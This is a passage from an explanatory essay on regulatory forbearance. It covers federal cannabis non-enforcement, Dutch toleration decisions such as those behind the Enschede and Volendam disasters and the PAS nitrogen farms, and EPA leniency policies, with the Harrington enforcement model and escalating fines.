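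The rider takes the decision away from prosecutors, so it is not forbearance. But it doesn't make the sales legal, and it lasts only as long as Congress renews it. The judges in *McIntosh* noted that Congress could fund such prosecutions "tomorrow", as Reason's *9th Circuit Says Feds May Not Prosecute State-Legal Medical Marijuana Suppliers* reported. Congress has renewed the rider every year since 2014, and a spending deal in January 2026 kept it, according to The Marijuana Herald's *U.S. Congress Drops Attempt to Block Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026). The rider has never covered recreational sales.

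### Banks and taxes

A bank that accepts deposits from a cannabis shop handles the proceeds of a federal crime and may itself break money-laundering laws. In 2014 the Justice Department extended its leniency to these offences, and the Treasury issued guidance that simplified the reports banks had to file on licensed cannabis customers. Some banks began to serve the industry.

Sessions withdrew the Justice Department's half of this arrangement in 2018. The Treasury's guidance stayed in place, but Mikos wondered how long it would last, since it referred to the Cole memo that Sessions had just cancelled. Mikos expected some banks to pull back from serving cannabis businesses. In 2020 Price noted that the federal ban still made it harder for these businesses to get banking services.

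The deterrence condition helps explain why banks were more cautious than the shops. Selling cannabis is a shop's whole business, while a bank earns only modest fees from a few extra accounts and could face criminal charges that threaten the rest of its business. Even a small chance of prosecution can outweigh those fees. A new administration that changes the policy can also prosecute any past offence for which the time limit has not expired.

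The tax authorities kept enforcing federal law against cannabis businesses even when the Justice Department chose not to prosecute them. Section 280E of the federal tax code denies ordinary business deductions to anyone who sells drugs in Schedule I or II, even with a state licence. Suppose a cannabis shop takes in $1 million a year, pays $600,000 for its stock and spends $300,000 on rent and wages, which leaves a profit of $100,000. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, an ordinary shop would owe $21,000. The cannabis shop can subtract the cost of its stock but not its rent or wages, so it pays tax on $400,000 and owes $84,000.

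### Whether announced leniency changes the law

The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Price (2014), in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty*, argues that this lets officials spare a particular offender for reasons specific to the case, but not excuse a whole category of offenders in advance unless Congress has authorised it. English kings once claimed the power to suspend laws or exempt people from them. Parliament rejected that power in 1689, and Price argues that the US Constitution denies it to presidents too. A president who could suspend laws by not enforcing them would have something like a second veto, which Congress could not override.

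Price accepts that prosecutors must set priorities when they cannot pursue every crime. He objects when officials use enforcement to replace a policy that Congress chose with one they prefer. He admits that the difference between the two is often one of attitude, with no clear line. He judges the cannabis memos "dubious but defensible", because they set priorities for prosecutors and left every seller at some risk of prosecution. He is harsher about the Treasury's 2013 announcement that, for a year, it would not collect penalties from larger employers who failed to offer health insurance. The announcement removed the deterrent completely, because employers knew in advance that they would not have to pay.

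This argument leads Price to suggest that officials may sometimes do better to keep their priorities private, so that people who don't know which offences go unpunished continue to obey the law. Such secrecy would differ sharply from Dutch practice, and it would make it harder for the public to see whether officials are favouring their friends.

Defenders of category-wide leniency reply that prosecutors have always practised it and that a published policy only makes it visible. *Heckler* rests partly on the fact that no agency can act against every violation, and federal prosecutors fell far short of doing so for cannabis. In the most recent years for which Price had data, they charged at most 93 people with possession, while state prosecutors brought about 750,000 such cases. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025) uses historical evidence and research on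 current practice to dispute the idea that prosecutors usually decide case by case.

The reply shows that some leniency is unavoidable, but not that officials should promise it in advance. Price also fears that such promises let Congress avoid updating unpopular laws. The cannabis case only weakly supports this concern. Congress left the ban in place while the industry grew, but Mikos wrote in 2018 that Congress had been content for 20 years to let the executive sort out the conflict with the states. Its inaction therefore began well before the Ogden memo.

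### Rescheduling in late 2026

The executive has since begun to change the law itself. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis and FDA-approved cannabis products to Schedule III, a less strict category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). Section 280E does not apply to that schedule. The order also gave businesses with state medical licences a faster way to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), according to JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions*.

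Legal status has subjected cannabis businesses to federal rules that they did not have to follow while the government merely tolerated their trade. The DEA set a deadline of 29 November for medical businesses that had applied to register. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that the agency's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis. Angell (2026), in *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*, reports that several companies have sued over the requirements and that the agency is contesting the suits.

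A separate proposal would move all cannabis to Schedule III. A DEA judge heard eleven days of evidence on it starting in late June, and in October he refused opponents' request to reopen the hearing, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). By 6 November, the parties had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not made his recommendation. Recreational cannabis remains in Schedule I. Even if the proposal succeeds, selling recreational cannabis will still be a federal crime, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis quoted by Marijuana Moment.

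## Tolerated breaches of Dutch environmental and safety permits

Dutch administrative courts hold that an authority with the power to stop a breach must normally use it, a rule known as the *beginselplicht tot handhaving*, or duty in principle to enforce. If the authority refuses, a neighbour who suffers from the breach can ask a judge to overturn the refusal. American courts, by contrast, seldom review a refusal to enforce.

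Judges used to find fairly quickly that a municipality had lost its right to act against a breach it had left alone for some years, according to a factsheet by VNG (2010), the association of Dutch municipalities. Early this century they began to give more weight to the people who objected to the breach. The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for most disputes over permits, has used a standard formula since mid-2004, according to the Provinciaal blad (2022), a provincial gazette. Under this formula, authorities must as a rule enforce, and only special circumstances can require them to hold back. In a case about building without a permit, the Raad van State (2019) gave the two main examples of such circumstances: a concrete prospect that the conduct will become legal, and enforcement that would be out of proportion to the interests it serves.

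On 5 March 2025 the court explained how to judge whether enforcement is proportionate. A judge asks whether it is suitable and necessary, and then whether it strikes a fair balance. The judge assumes throughout that enforcement serves the public interest, and finds it disproportionate only if something in the particular case outweighs that interest. According to the Raad van State's *Jurisprudentieoverzicht*, its annual summary of case law, an authority may also have to refrain from enforcing if doing so would break a promise or treat like cases differently.

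The duty applies most strongly to breaches that somebody complains about. Bröring and Outhuijse (2020) comment on a ruling that an authority does not violate equal treatment merely by penalising one offender at a neighbour's request while leaving similar unreported cases alone. Neighbours and campaign groups therefore strongly influence which breaches the authorities pursue.

### How a toleration decision works

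A company that shreds waste wood might install a second shredder and then wait about six months for the province to decide on its permit application. If it runs the machine before then, it breaks the law.

The company asks the province to let it start early. An official checks that the application is complete and that there is no obvious reason to refuse a permit, because toleration requires a concrete prospect of one. The official then weighs the cost of an idle shredder against the noise and fire risk for the neighbours. If the province agrees, it issues a toleration decision that names the breach and sets conditions. The shredder may run only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the wood pile must stay below 500 cubic metres, and the company must install extra fire hoses before it starts. The toleration ends when the province decides on the permit, or on 1 October at the latest.

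No statute regulates these decisions. The government set limits on them in a 1996 policy paper, *Gedogen in Nederland* ("Toleration in the Netherlands"). It accepted toleration where enforcement would be plainly unfair, where leaving the breach alone would better serve the rule's purpose, or where a more important interest justified it. Even then, according to the law firm Law & More's guide *Tolerance decision*, an authority may tolerate a breach only in exceptional cases, to a limited extent and for a limited time, explicitly and in writing, and after openly weighing the interests.

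A neighbour who objects to the shredder usually cannot appeal against the toleration decision, because the courts do not count it as a formal decision. But she can ask the province to enforce the law. If the province refuses, she can challenge the refusal in court, because it does count as a formal decision. The judge can then examine whether a permit really was in prospect and whether the province gave enough weight to her interests.

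Toleration gives the company only limited protection, since prosecutors can still bring charges and neighbours can still sue. Law & More also warn against oral toleration, which firms cannot prove later, and toleration without an end date, which can run for years and cause serious hardship when the authority withdraws it. The authority can also reverse a toleration decision. *Terugkomen op gedoogbesluit met formele rechtskracht* (Tjepkema and Vermeer, 2013) discusses a 2012 case in which the Council of State held that changed circumstances gave an authority enough reason to do so, although the authority had failed to consider compensation.

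Unlike the national guideline for coffeeshops, a toleration decision covers one breach by one firm. The authority can therefore fit the conditions to the danger more easily, but it has to understand the danger first.

### Enschede and Volendam

On 13 May 2000, a fire at the S.E. Fireworks depot in Enschede set off explosions that killed 23 people, four of them firefighters, and injured about 950. The blasts flattened much of the residential district around the depot.

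The company had stored more fireworks than its permit allowed, and heavier ones, and had put storage containers on the site without permission. City officials knew about the containers, but instead of ordering the company to remove them, they later changed the permit to allow them. The officials did not know how dangerous the stock was, because many of the boxes were labelled with too low a hazard class.

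An official inquiry led by Marten Oosting, a former national ombudsman, reported in early 2001. It could not establish what had started the fire, but it attributed the scale of the disaster to the amount and type of fireworks and how the company stored them. It held the company primarily responsible. It also criticised the city for its permits and inspections, and the national government for failing to learn from a 1991 explosion at another fireworks company in Culemborg.

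Only part of this was forbearance. The city knowingly tolerated the containers, but it had not recognised the heavy fireworks and so could not have decided to tolerate them. The two failings made each other worse. Officials who misjudged the stock had no reason to think a few extra containers mattered much, and legalising them seemed a formality.

The second disaster came less than eight months later. Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2001, Christmas decorations caught fire in 't Hemeltje, a crowded café in the town of Volendam. Fourteen young people died. The economist Guido Suurmond puts the number of injured at about 300 in *Enforcing fire safety in the catering industry* (2008), although the summary on the book's cover gives "more than two hundred".

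The owner had let in too many people, hung flammable decorations and provided inadequate emergency exits. He also lacked the required licence certifying that the café was safe to use. The municipality, Edam-Volendam, had deliberately stopped granting these licences and employed nobody to inspect bars and restaurants for fire safety. The provincial and national governments, which should have supervised the municipality, did not step in. The official inquiry, led by Hans Alders, found that sparklers had set the decorations alight. It held the owner mainly responsible but also blamed the authorities.

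The municipality of Edam-Volendam knew that cafés were operating without licences and left them alone, which fits the definition of forbearance. It did not know about the blocked or missing exits in each café because it had chosen not to look. Its lax enforcement was not unusual. Suurmond reports that fewer than 30 per cent of the Dutch buildings that needed a licence had one at the time, that inspections were rare and that officials hardly ever acted on the violations they found. A government committee had warned in 1998 of serious gaps in enforcement, including in fire safety.

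Both municipalities' leniency was unlike the toleration decision for the shredder company. The limits in the 1996 paper would have required Edam-Volendam to name each café's breach, attach conditions and set an end date, which it could not have done without visiting each café.

### The price of stricter fire-safety enforcement

After Enschede, the government tightened the rules for fireworks companies and required large depots to be located away from homes. After Volendam, municipalities began to clear the backlog of fire-safety licences and to inspect the buildings regularly, starting with bars and restaurants. Most municipalities planned to visit each one at least once a year, with extra checks at Christmas and Carnival.

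The officials Suurmond interviewed in 13 municipalities said they still seldom imposed sanctions. One consultancy estimated that municipalities did so in about 1 per cent of cases. The chance of detection had risen sharply, but the expected penalty remained small because officials mostly gave advice and warnings. Owners had become more careful about decorations and fire extinguishers, but inspectors kept finding many other violations, even though they usually announced their visits and came during the day.

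Suurmond then asked whether the stricter regime was worth its total cost, which he estimated at €13.0 million to €23.7 million a year. The owners bore about three-quarters of this, as they had to alter their buildings and spend time on safety procedures. The rest went on licences, inspections and administration.

To measure the benefits, he estimated the annual cost of fires in bars and restaurants before the change. From 1993 to 2001, an average of 348 fires a year caused €17.6 million in direct financial damage and cost fire brigades €1.8 million. Deaths and injuries added €11.1 million, at about €2.4 million for each death and €0.23 million for each serious injury, based on Dutch figures for road accidents. The total was €30.4 million a year, the most that perfect enforcement could save.

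If enforcement prevents a share e of this damage, it pays for itself only when

e × 30.4 ≥ C,

where C is the yearly cost in millions of euros. With C at 13.0, e must be at least 43 per cent. With C at 23.7, it must be 78 per cent. A cut of a quarter would never be enough, and a cut of half would be enough only if the costs were near the low end.

Suurmond found no data linking inspections to fire damage, so he could not estimate e or say whether the policy had paid off. He thought a cut in damage of more than 40 per cent unlikely, because arson and faulty machines caused many of the fires and safety rules for owners do little to stop arson. In 2002–2005 the number of fires fell to 272 a year, but average financial damage rose to €31.5 million. Most of the fall in the number of fires had come around 1998, before Volendam.

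The estimate depends on how one counts a rare disaster. Of the 20 deaths in Suurmond's nine years of data, 14 happened at Volendam. He corrected the official death count for 2001 but not the injury count. That count was 113 for all bar and restaurant fires that year, well below his own figure for Volendam alone. Raising it to 300 would add about €5 million a year to the damage and lower the break-even range to between 37 and 67 per cent. Even then, the policy would have to prevent a large share of all fire damage to break even. The estimate also leaves out profits that businesses lose after a fire.

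His results give some support to officials who think full enforcement can cost more than it saves, but they don't support what Edam-Volendam did. Suurmond compared the cost of a more intensive regime with the damage under the old one, and he did not show that ignoring a café with too few exits was ever sensible. He also pointed out that strict enforcement could have been cheaper. The fire-safety rules were nearly the same for every building, so the government could have put them in a national decree and inspected cafés directly, without first issuing thousands of licences. This would have saved more than €10 million in start-up costs. The government planned to make that change in 2008.

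Even stricter proposals looked worse. If owners had to renew their licences every five years and admit inspectors every quarter, fire damage might have to fall by an impossible 125 per cent to justify the expense.

### The farms without nitrogen permits

The largest current case of Dutch toleration began when the courts struck down a permit exemption. Livestock manure gives off ammonia, which adds nitrogen to the soil of nature reserves and harms plants that need poor soil. European law protects many of these reserves, so a farm whose emissions may damage them needs a permit.

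In July 2015 the government introduced the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), which exempted small emitters from this requirement. A project that deposited no more than 1 mole of nitrogen, about 14 grams, per hectare per year on vulnerable nature needed no permit. If it deposited more than 0.05 mole, the owner had to notify the authorities, according to the Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State rejected the programme, which left businesses that had followed its rules operating without a valid permit.

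Most PAS notifiers (*PAS-melders* in Dutch) are farms. There were originally 3,637, and 2,478 asked the government to legalise their activities. By June 2026, officials had confirmed that 1,448 qualified and were waiting for a solution, but only 19 had a final permit, according to the agriculture minister's letter to the Dutch senate, *Kamerbrief PAS-melders* (2026).

Soon after the 2019 ruling, ministers had promised to legalise these businesses, and parliament made the national government and the provinces responsible for doing so. Under the programme, all of them were supposed to be able to apply for a permit by mid-2025. In September 2025 the lower house agreed to allow three more years, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2026). The minister now wants every confirmed notifier to submit a plan for becoming legal by 1 March 2028, and the cabinet has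 set aside €350 million to help. A farm can reduce its emissions, obtain nitrogen rights from another business, move, or close part or all of its operations. In an earlier letter to the lower house, the government also promised not to argue before June 2029 that the owners' claims for damages had expired.

The obstacle is that a province can rarely offset a farm's nitrogen with cuts made elsewhere. Those cuts count only if nature reserves do not need them to recover, and many reserves are in poor condition. The minister wrote that the country's 17 "nitrogen banks", which register such cuts so that others can use them, held little or no usable room. Many authorities have wholly or partly stopped granting nitrogen permits, according to Van Velzen-de Boer (2025).

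The environmental group Mobilisation for the Environment (MOB) has asked provinces to enforce the permit requirement. Three of its requests, about a biomass plant, a dairy farm and a meat processor, reached the Council of State after the provinces of Utrecht and Overijssel refused them. On 28 February 2024 the court accepted that a province could hold off enforcement against a notifier until mid-2025, according to the dairy magazine Melkvee's *Handhaving PAS-melders voorlopig van de baan*. It relied on five reasons taken together, including the owners' justified reliance on the old programme, the ministers' promises and the plan to legalise all notifiers by that date.

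The court required the provinces to work out what each business's emissions would do to nature in the meantime and to strike a reasonable balance between nature and the owner's interests. The provinces could limit the harm with extra measures, such as a ban on spreading manure on certain land. Both had failed to justify their refusals properly, so they had to decide again.

The notifiers have a better claim to leniency than most offenders. They did what the government told them to do, so tolerating them is unlikely to encourage other firms to break the rules. MOB disputes this in some cases. Its lawyer, Valentijn Wösten, alleges that a pig farmer in Reeuwijk had expanded illegally before the programme began and used a notification in July 2015 to cover it up, according to Agraaf's *Zuid-Holland moet handhavingsverzoek van PAS-melder opnieuw beoordelen*. If so, leniency would reward him for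 an ordinary violation. The farmer's notification put his extra emissions below the limit, and the allegation does not prove that the notification was false. A court in The Hague ordered Provincie Zuid-Holland to reconsider its refusal to act.

The owners also went to court to make the government keep its promise. On 17 February 2026 the court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch refused to order the State to legalise their activities and did not suspend enforcement (Haarsma, 2026, *PAS-uitspraak van Den Bosch*). But it held that the State had acted unlawfully toward them and might have to pay damages, according to a motion in the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). An owner may therefore be able to claim damages for the loss of a permit and still be ordered to stop.

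The 2024 rulings covered only the period until mid-2025. In the June letter, the minister argued that the new programme gives provinces grounds to keep refusing MOB's requests if the owner cooperates in finding a solution. The argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because the court then relied partly on a deadline that the government has since missed. Members of the Eerste Kamer from the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA asked how three more years of production without permits could be compatible with European nature law.

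The government's lawyers were more hopeful about permits in general. Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they advised that the cabinet's wider plans to cut nitrogen offered a prospect of granting permits again. For the notifiers, though, the cabinet sees no national solution and offers schemes to help owners look for individual ones, according to Nijkerk.nieuws.nl's *Gelderland vraagt kabinet om PAS-melders te legaliseren* (2026). Gelderland, a large farming province, has rejected most of the enforcement requests it received. By early December 2026 it had legalised five businesses, and more than 130 others were still waiting.

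## US pollution law, from waived penalties to escalating fines

In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised leniency to every plant in the country that could not monitor and report its pollution because of the pandemic. This promise was far broader than a Dutch toleration decision. The EPA has practised two narrower kinds of leniency for much longer. It treats many first violations leniently but repeat offenders harshly, and it reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations.

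American pollution law depends heavily on what polluters report about themselves. A factory with a permit to discharge into a river regularly reports to the authorities how much of each pollutant it released. If the amount is over the limit, the factory has reported its own violation. Large plants that don't monitor their air emissions continuously have to test their smokestacks from time to time. State agencies do most of the inspections.

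### The pandemic policy of 2020

On 20 March 2020 the head of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, asked President Trump for relief from "non-essential" duties such as routine testing and reporting. The EPA announced its policy six days later and backdated it to 13 March. Susan Bodine (2020), head of the agency's enforcement office, wrote in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* that the EPA did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, training or reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause.

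Firms still had to make every effort to comply. If a factory missed a monthly water test because its laboratory had closed, it had to record the dates, the cause and its response, and resume testing as soon as it could. If the pandemic made reporting the lapse impracticable, the factory could keep this record in its own files until the agency asked for it. Afterwards, it would not normally have to make up missed tests that were due more often than every three months.

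The EPA made no such promise about pollution itself. A plant that exceeded an emission limit had to notify the authorities quickly, and the agency would "consider the circumstances" before deciding what to do. The policy did not cover crimes or accidental spills, and the EPA expected drinking-water suppliers to keep sampling as usual. Defenders at AEI, a free-market think tank, stressed that the agency had not relaxed any emission standard. An EPA official told McClatchy that she had no authority to suspend the legal obligation to comply (*EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*, 2020).

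The policy only partly fits the definition of forbearance. The EPA promised leniency before it knew who would break the rules, and it might never learn of a missed test if the factory kept the record in its own files. Several states and environmental groups sued to overturn the policy. The EPA ended it on 31 August 2020, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *How regulators loosened pollution reins during early days of COVID-19* (2020).

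Few firms formally used the policy. In *More Permission to Pollute*, Nost, Breseman and colleagues examined the EPA's compliance database for March and April 2020. Only 325 facilities told the agency that COVID-19 had kept them from filing water-pollution reports, but 16,550 filed late or not at all. Plants also carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a drop of 40 per cent.

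The policy did not cause all of these gaps. More water reports were missing or late than in two of the three previous springs, but fewer than in the third, which means many plants were already filing late or not at all. Reporting also fell in parts of Oklahoma and Texas that had not shut down, so the pandemic is a doubtful excuse there.

Reported violations of water-pollution limits fell by 20 per cent, from about 25,000 to 20,000. Part of the fall may be real, since some factories had closed or cut production. But Nost and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much, because plants were testing and reporting less. The EPA kept its emission limits but waived fines for missed tests. In the deterrence condition, the waiver raises t, the share of breaches the regulator tolerates, for that minor offence. It also lowers p, the chance of detection, for any excess pollution the tests would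 have revealed.

### Studies of pollution near regulated plants

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared changes in air pollution between 24 February and 25 April 2020 in counties with at least six plants listed in the Toxics Release Inventory and counties with fewer. The inventory is a federal register of plants that release toxic chemicals. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that changed pollution equally in both, such as a national fall in traffic. They also adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, estimated from mobile-phone data.

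After the announcement, fine-particle pollution in the counties with more plants rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre (roughly a tenth) relative to the others. Persico and Johnson attributed the rise to the EPA's policy and linked it to more COVID-19 cases and more deaths.

The timing makes this hard to establish. The EPA announced its policy just as lockdowns were changing work and travel across the country, and industrial counties may have changed differently in ways that phone data don't capture. The study also did not identify which plants used the policy or whether those plants polluted more. *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States* (Evans, Grant and colleagues, 2022) describes how many states introduced their own waivers during the pandemic, so the federal policy was not the only relaxation.

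The study's health estimates changed considerably between versions. E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy* reported increases of 19 per cent in daily death rates and almost 39 per cent in cases in the counties with more plants. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* described a version that had been through one round of peer review, in which deaths rose by 10 per cent and cases by 53 per cent. The pollution finding is more plausible than either set of health figures, but it too is suggestive at best.

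A smaller Californian study, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), had a similar result. It found that fine-particle pollution in Contra Costa County, which has four oil refineries, stayed at its 2009–2019 average despite the lockdown. The study compared only two pairs of counties, too few to separate the effect of the policy from that of local weather or traffic.

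### Forbearance and exemptions since 2025

In March 2025 the EPA's acting head of enforcement told staff not to shut down any stage of energy production or power generation unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to human health or a law expressly required a shutdown (Hall 2025, *Implementing National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives Consistently with Executive Orders*). This is forbearance in the choice of sanction. The EPA can still fine a power plant that breaks the law, but the plant's owner knows that closure is very unlikely. The agency has largely removed shutdown, the top of responsive regulation's enforcement pyramid, for a whole industry.

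Hall also told staff to stop focusing on methane from oil and gas facilities. Not looking for new leaks is not forbearance. But staff now needed approval from headquarters for any order or settlement over methane violations they had already found, and if headquarters refuses and the violation continues, that is forbearance. Staff also needed approval to enforce any rule the agency was reconsidering, which resembles tolerating conduct because it may soon be lawful.

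In December 2025, a second memo, *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), told staff to begin with advice, training and informal measures, and to use formal enforcement if these did not achieve rapid compliance. Emergencies, knowing and repeated violations, and refusals to hand over records could still justify immediate action. On paper this is close to responsive regulation, but the memo also required staff to refer any ambiguity in a rule to senior officials, including ambiguities raised by a firm under investigation, and to get approval before seeking independent audits in a settlement. *Trump EPA preaches 'compliance first.' Does that mean enforcement last?* (Bogardus, 2025) quotes an EPA employee who predicted that the memo would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks". Whether the memo amounts to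 forbearance depends on what officials do when a firm ignores their advice.

Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years. According to Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025), the president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. Olalde (2026) reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that more than 180 facilities had received exemptions after their owners requested them by email. No president had used the power in the previous 55 years, according to a complaint published by Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group.

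These exemptions count as forbearance only if they are invalid, as opponents argue. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, says many coal plants admitted in their requests that they already had the equipment to meet the tighter limits. If that is right, the president's finding that the technology was unavailable is hard to defend for those plants.

Twelve environmental groups sued in June 2025 over the exemption of 68 coal-fired power plants from an air emissions rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. In February 2026, within a year of the exemption, the EPA repealed parts of the rule, and the government argued that the lawsuit no longer had a purpose, as Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026) reported.

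A state can also exempt a polluter by how it classifies equipment. The AI company SpaceXAI powers its Colossus 2 data centre with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators treated the turbines as mobile equipment because each was due to stay for less than 12 months, which exempted them from the permits a power plant needs. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements to compare the air around the site with the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres rose by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations.

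They ruled out two nearby power plants and construction work as the main cause, and the increase grew as SpaceXAI added turbines. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, whose officials had no say in Mississippi's decision. Using an air-quality model, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four premature deaths a year, more than 80 per cent of them outside Mississippi. They also calculate that, over 30 years, catalytic filters on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times the filters' cost. Over a single temporary stay at a site, the filters would cost more than the damage they prevent, so a regulator that judges each stay separately will not find them worthwhile.

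### Leniency that runs out

In the 1980s economists noticed that American firms obeyed pollution rules much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance. The simple deterrence model predicted less compliance. *Regulatory dealing* calls this the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

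In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the first group and imposes small fines or none. It inspects the second group often and fines violators heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and it can return only after passing an inspection.

Suppose the paint factory can meet its solvent cap by running a filter that costs c = €200,000 a year, and the law limits the fine to F = €300,000. In the lenient group, inspectors visit with probability p₁ = 0.2 a year and impose no fine, so the factory leaves the filter off. In the watched group, they visit with probability p₂ = 0.5. A factory that passes an inspection there returns to the lenient group with probability u = 0.4, so running the filter gives it a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent chance of returning each year.

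An owner who looked only one year ahead would break the rule even in the watched group, because the expected fine is €150,000 and the filter costs €200,000. An owner who looks further ahead also considers how much more it costs to be in the watched group than in the lenient one. If a euro next year is worth δ = 0.9 euros today, and the factory runs its filter only when watched, this difference in today's money is

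D = c / (1 − δ + δp₁ + δp₂u),

or about €435,000. The factory runs the filter in the watched group if

c ≤ p₂F + δp₂uD.

The first term on the right is the expected fine of €150,000. The second, about €78,000, is the value of a 20 per cent chance of moving to the lenient group next year. Together they exceed the cost of the filter, so the factory complies. On average it spends five years in the lenient group before an inspector catches it, then five years in the watched group before it leaves. It therefore complies half the time and never pays a fine.

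If the agency spread the same number of inspections evenly, each factory would face a 35 per cent chance of a visit every year. Even if every violation found brought the full fine, the expected penalty would be only €105,000, and the factory would never run its filter. Leniency in the first group strengthens the threat in the second, because a watched firm can regain lenient treatment by complying.

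The example also shows the model's limits, because the factory still pollutes illegally half the time. Inspecting the lenient group more often would catch violators sooner, but it would also give firms less reason to return to that group. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reported a laboratory experiment that moved participants between two such inspection groups. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the paper attributed to people's limited ability to calculate the best choice.

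*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the paradox, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Both explanations treat the EPA's leniency as strategic, but an agency that was merely short of staff might also leave many violations unpunished.

### What escalating fines achieve

The EPA's enforcement of air-pollution law works somewhat like Harrington's two-group system. The agency labels the worst offenders "high priority violators", and repeat offenders face higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled how plants subject to this enforcement decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They used data on enforcement and investment to estimate how much plants dislike fines, the label and the cost of new equipment, then calculated what would happen if the penalty no longer depended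 on a plant's record.

If the regulator replaced escalating fines with flat ones but kept total fines the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep the damage the same, the regulator would have to increase fines by 519 per cent. In the model, violations occur partly by chance. A flat fine costs a plant that had one unlucky breakdown as much as a plant that keeps putting off repairs, while an escalating fine falls mainly on the second plant and gives it a reason to invest.

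These figures come from a simulation because no regulator actually abolished escalation. Their accuracy depends on how well the model describes plants' costs and foresight, but the estimated effect is large enough that moderate errors in the model would probably not reverse it.

The 2020 pandemic policy lacked this kind of escalation, because a plant's past record did not affect whether it qualified. Of the 38 plants that reported high-priority air violations in March and April 2020, Nost and colleagues found that seven had been out of compliance in all 12 previous quarters. Under escalating enforcement, these seven plants would have the weakest claim to leniency.

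Fines also deter violations at plants that weren't fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation, as mills that saw another mill fined concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

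The two studies are compatible. A regulator can forgive many first violations if it visibly punishes some firms that fail to improve. Shimshack and Ward did not test whether an announced policy of leniency has the opposite effect on other plants, but their explanation suggests that it might. Their finding about sanctions without fines also gives reason to doubt the "compliance first" policy if officials seldom move beyond advice and warnings.

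### Leniency in return for disclosure

The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2000, reduces penalties for firms that find and report their own violations. A firm must meet nine conditions to get the full benefit:

- It found the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance.
- It found it voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law already required.
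- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before the government or someone else was likely to have found the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five.
- The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent danger or break the terms of an earlier order or agreement.
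- It cooperated with the agency.

An EPA penalty usually has two parts. One recovers the money that the firm saved by breaking the rule, and the other reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the second part if the firm meets all nine conditions, and cuts it by 75 per cent if the firm meets all except the first. The agency can still recover the firm's savings, but it generally does not recommend criminal prosecution.

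Suppose a factory discovers that it never filed reports on a chemical it stores. Not filing saved it $10,000, and the EPA would normally add $100,000 to the penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory found the problem through an audit and meets the other conditions, it pays at most $10,000. If a manager noticed it by chance, the factory pays up to $35,000. If the factory says nothing and an inspector finds the omission, it pays $110,000.

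Under the Audit Policy, the EPA gives up part of the penalty, but it learns of a violation it might never have found, and the firm has to correct it. Unlike the pandemic policy, the Audit Policy always requires prompt disclosure, and its limit on repeat violations stops a firm from using it to excuse the same breach repeatedly.

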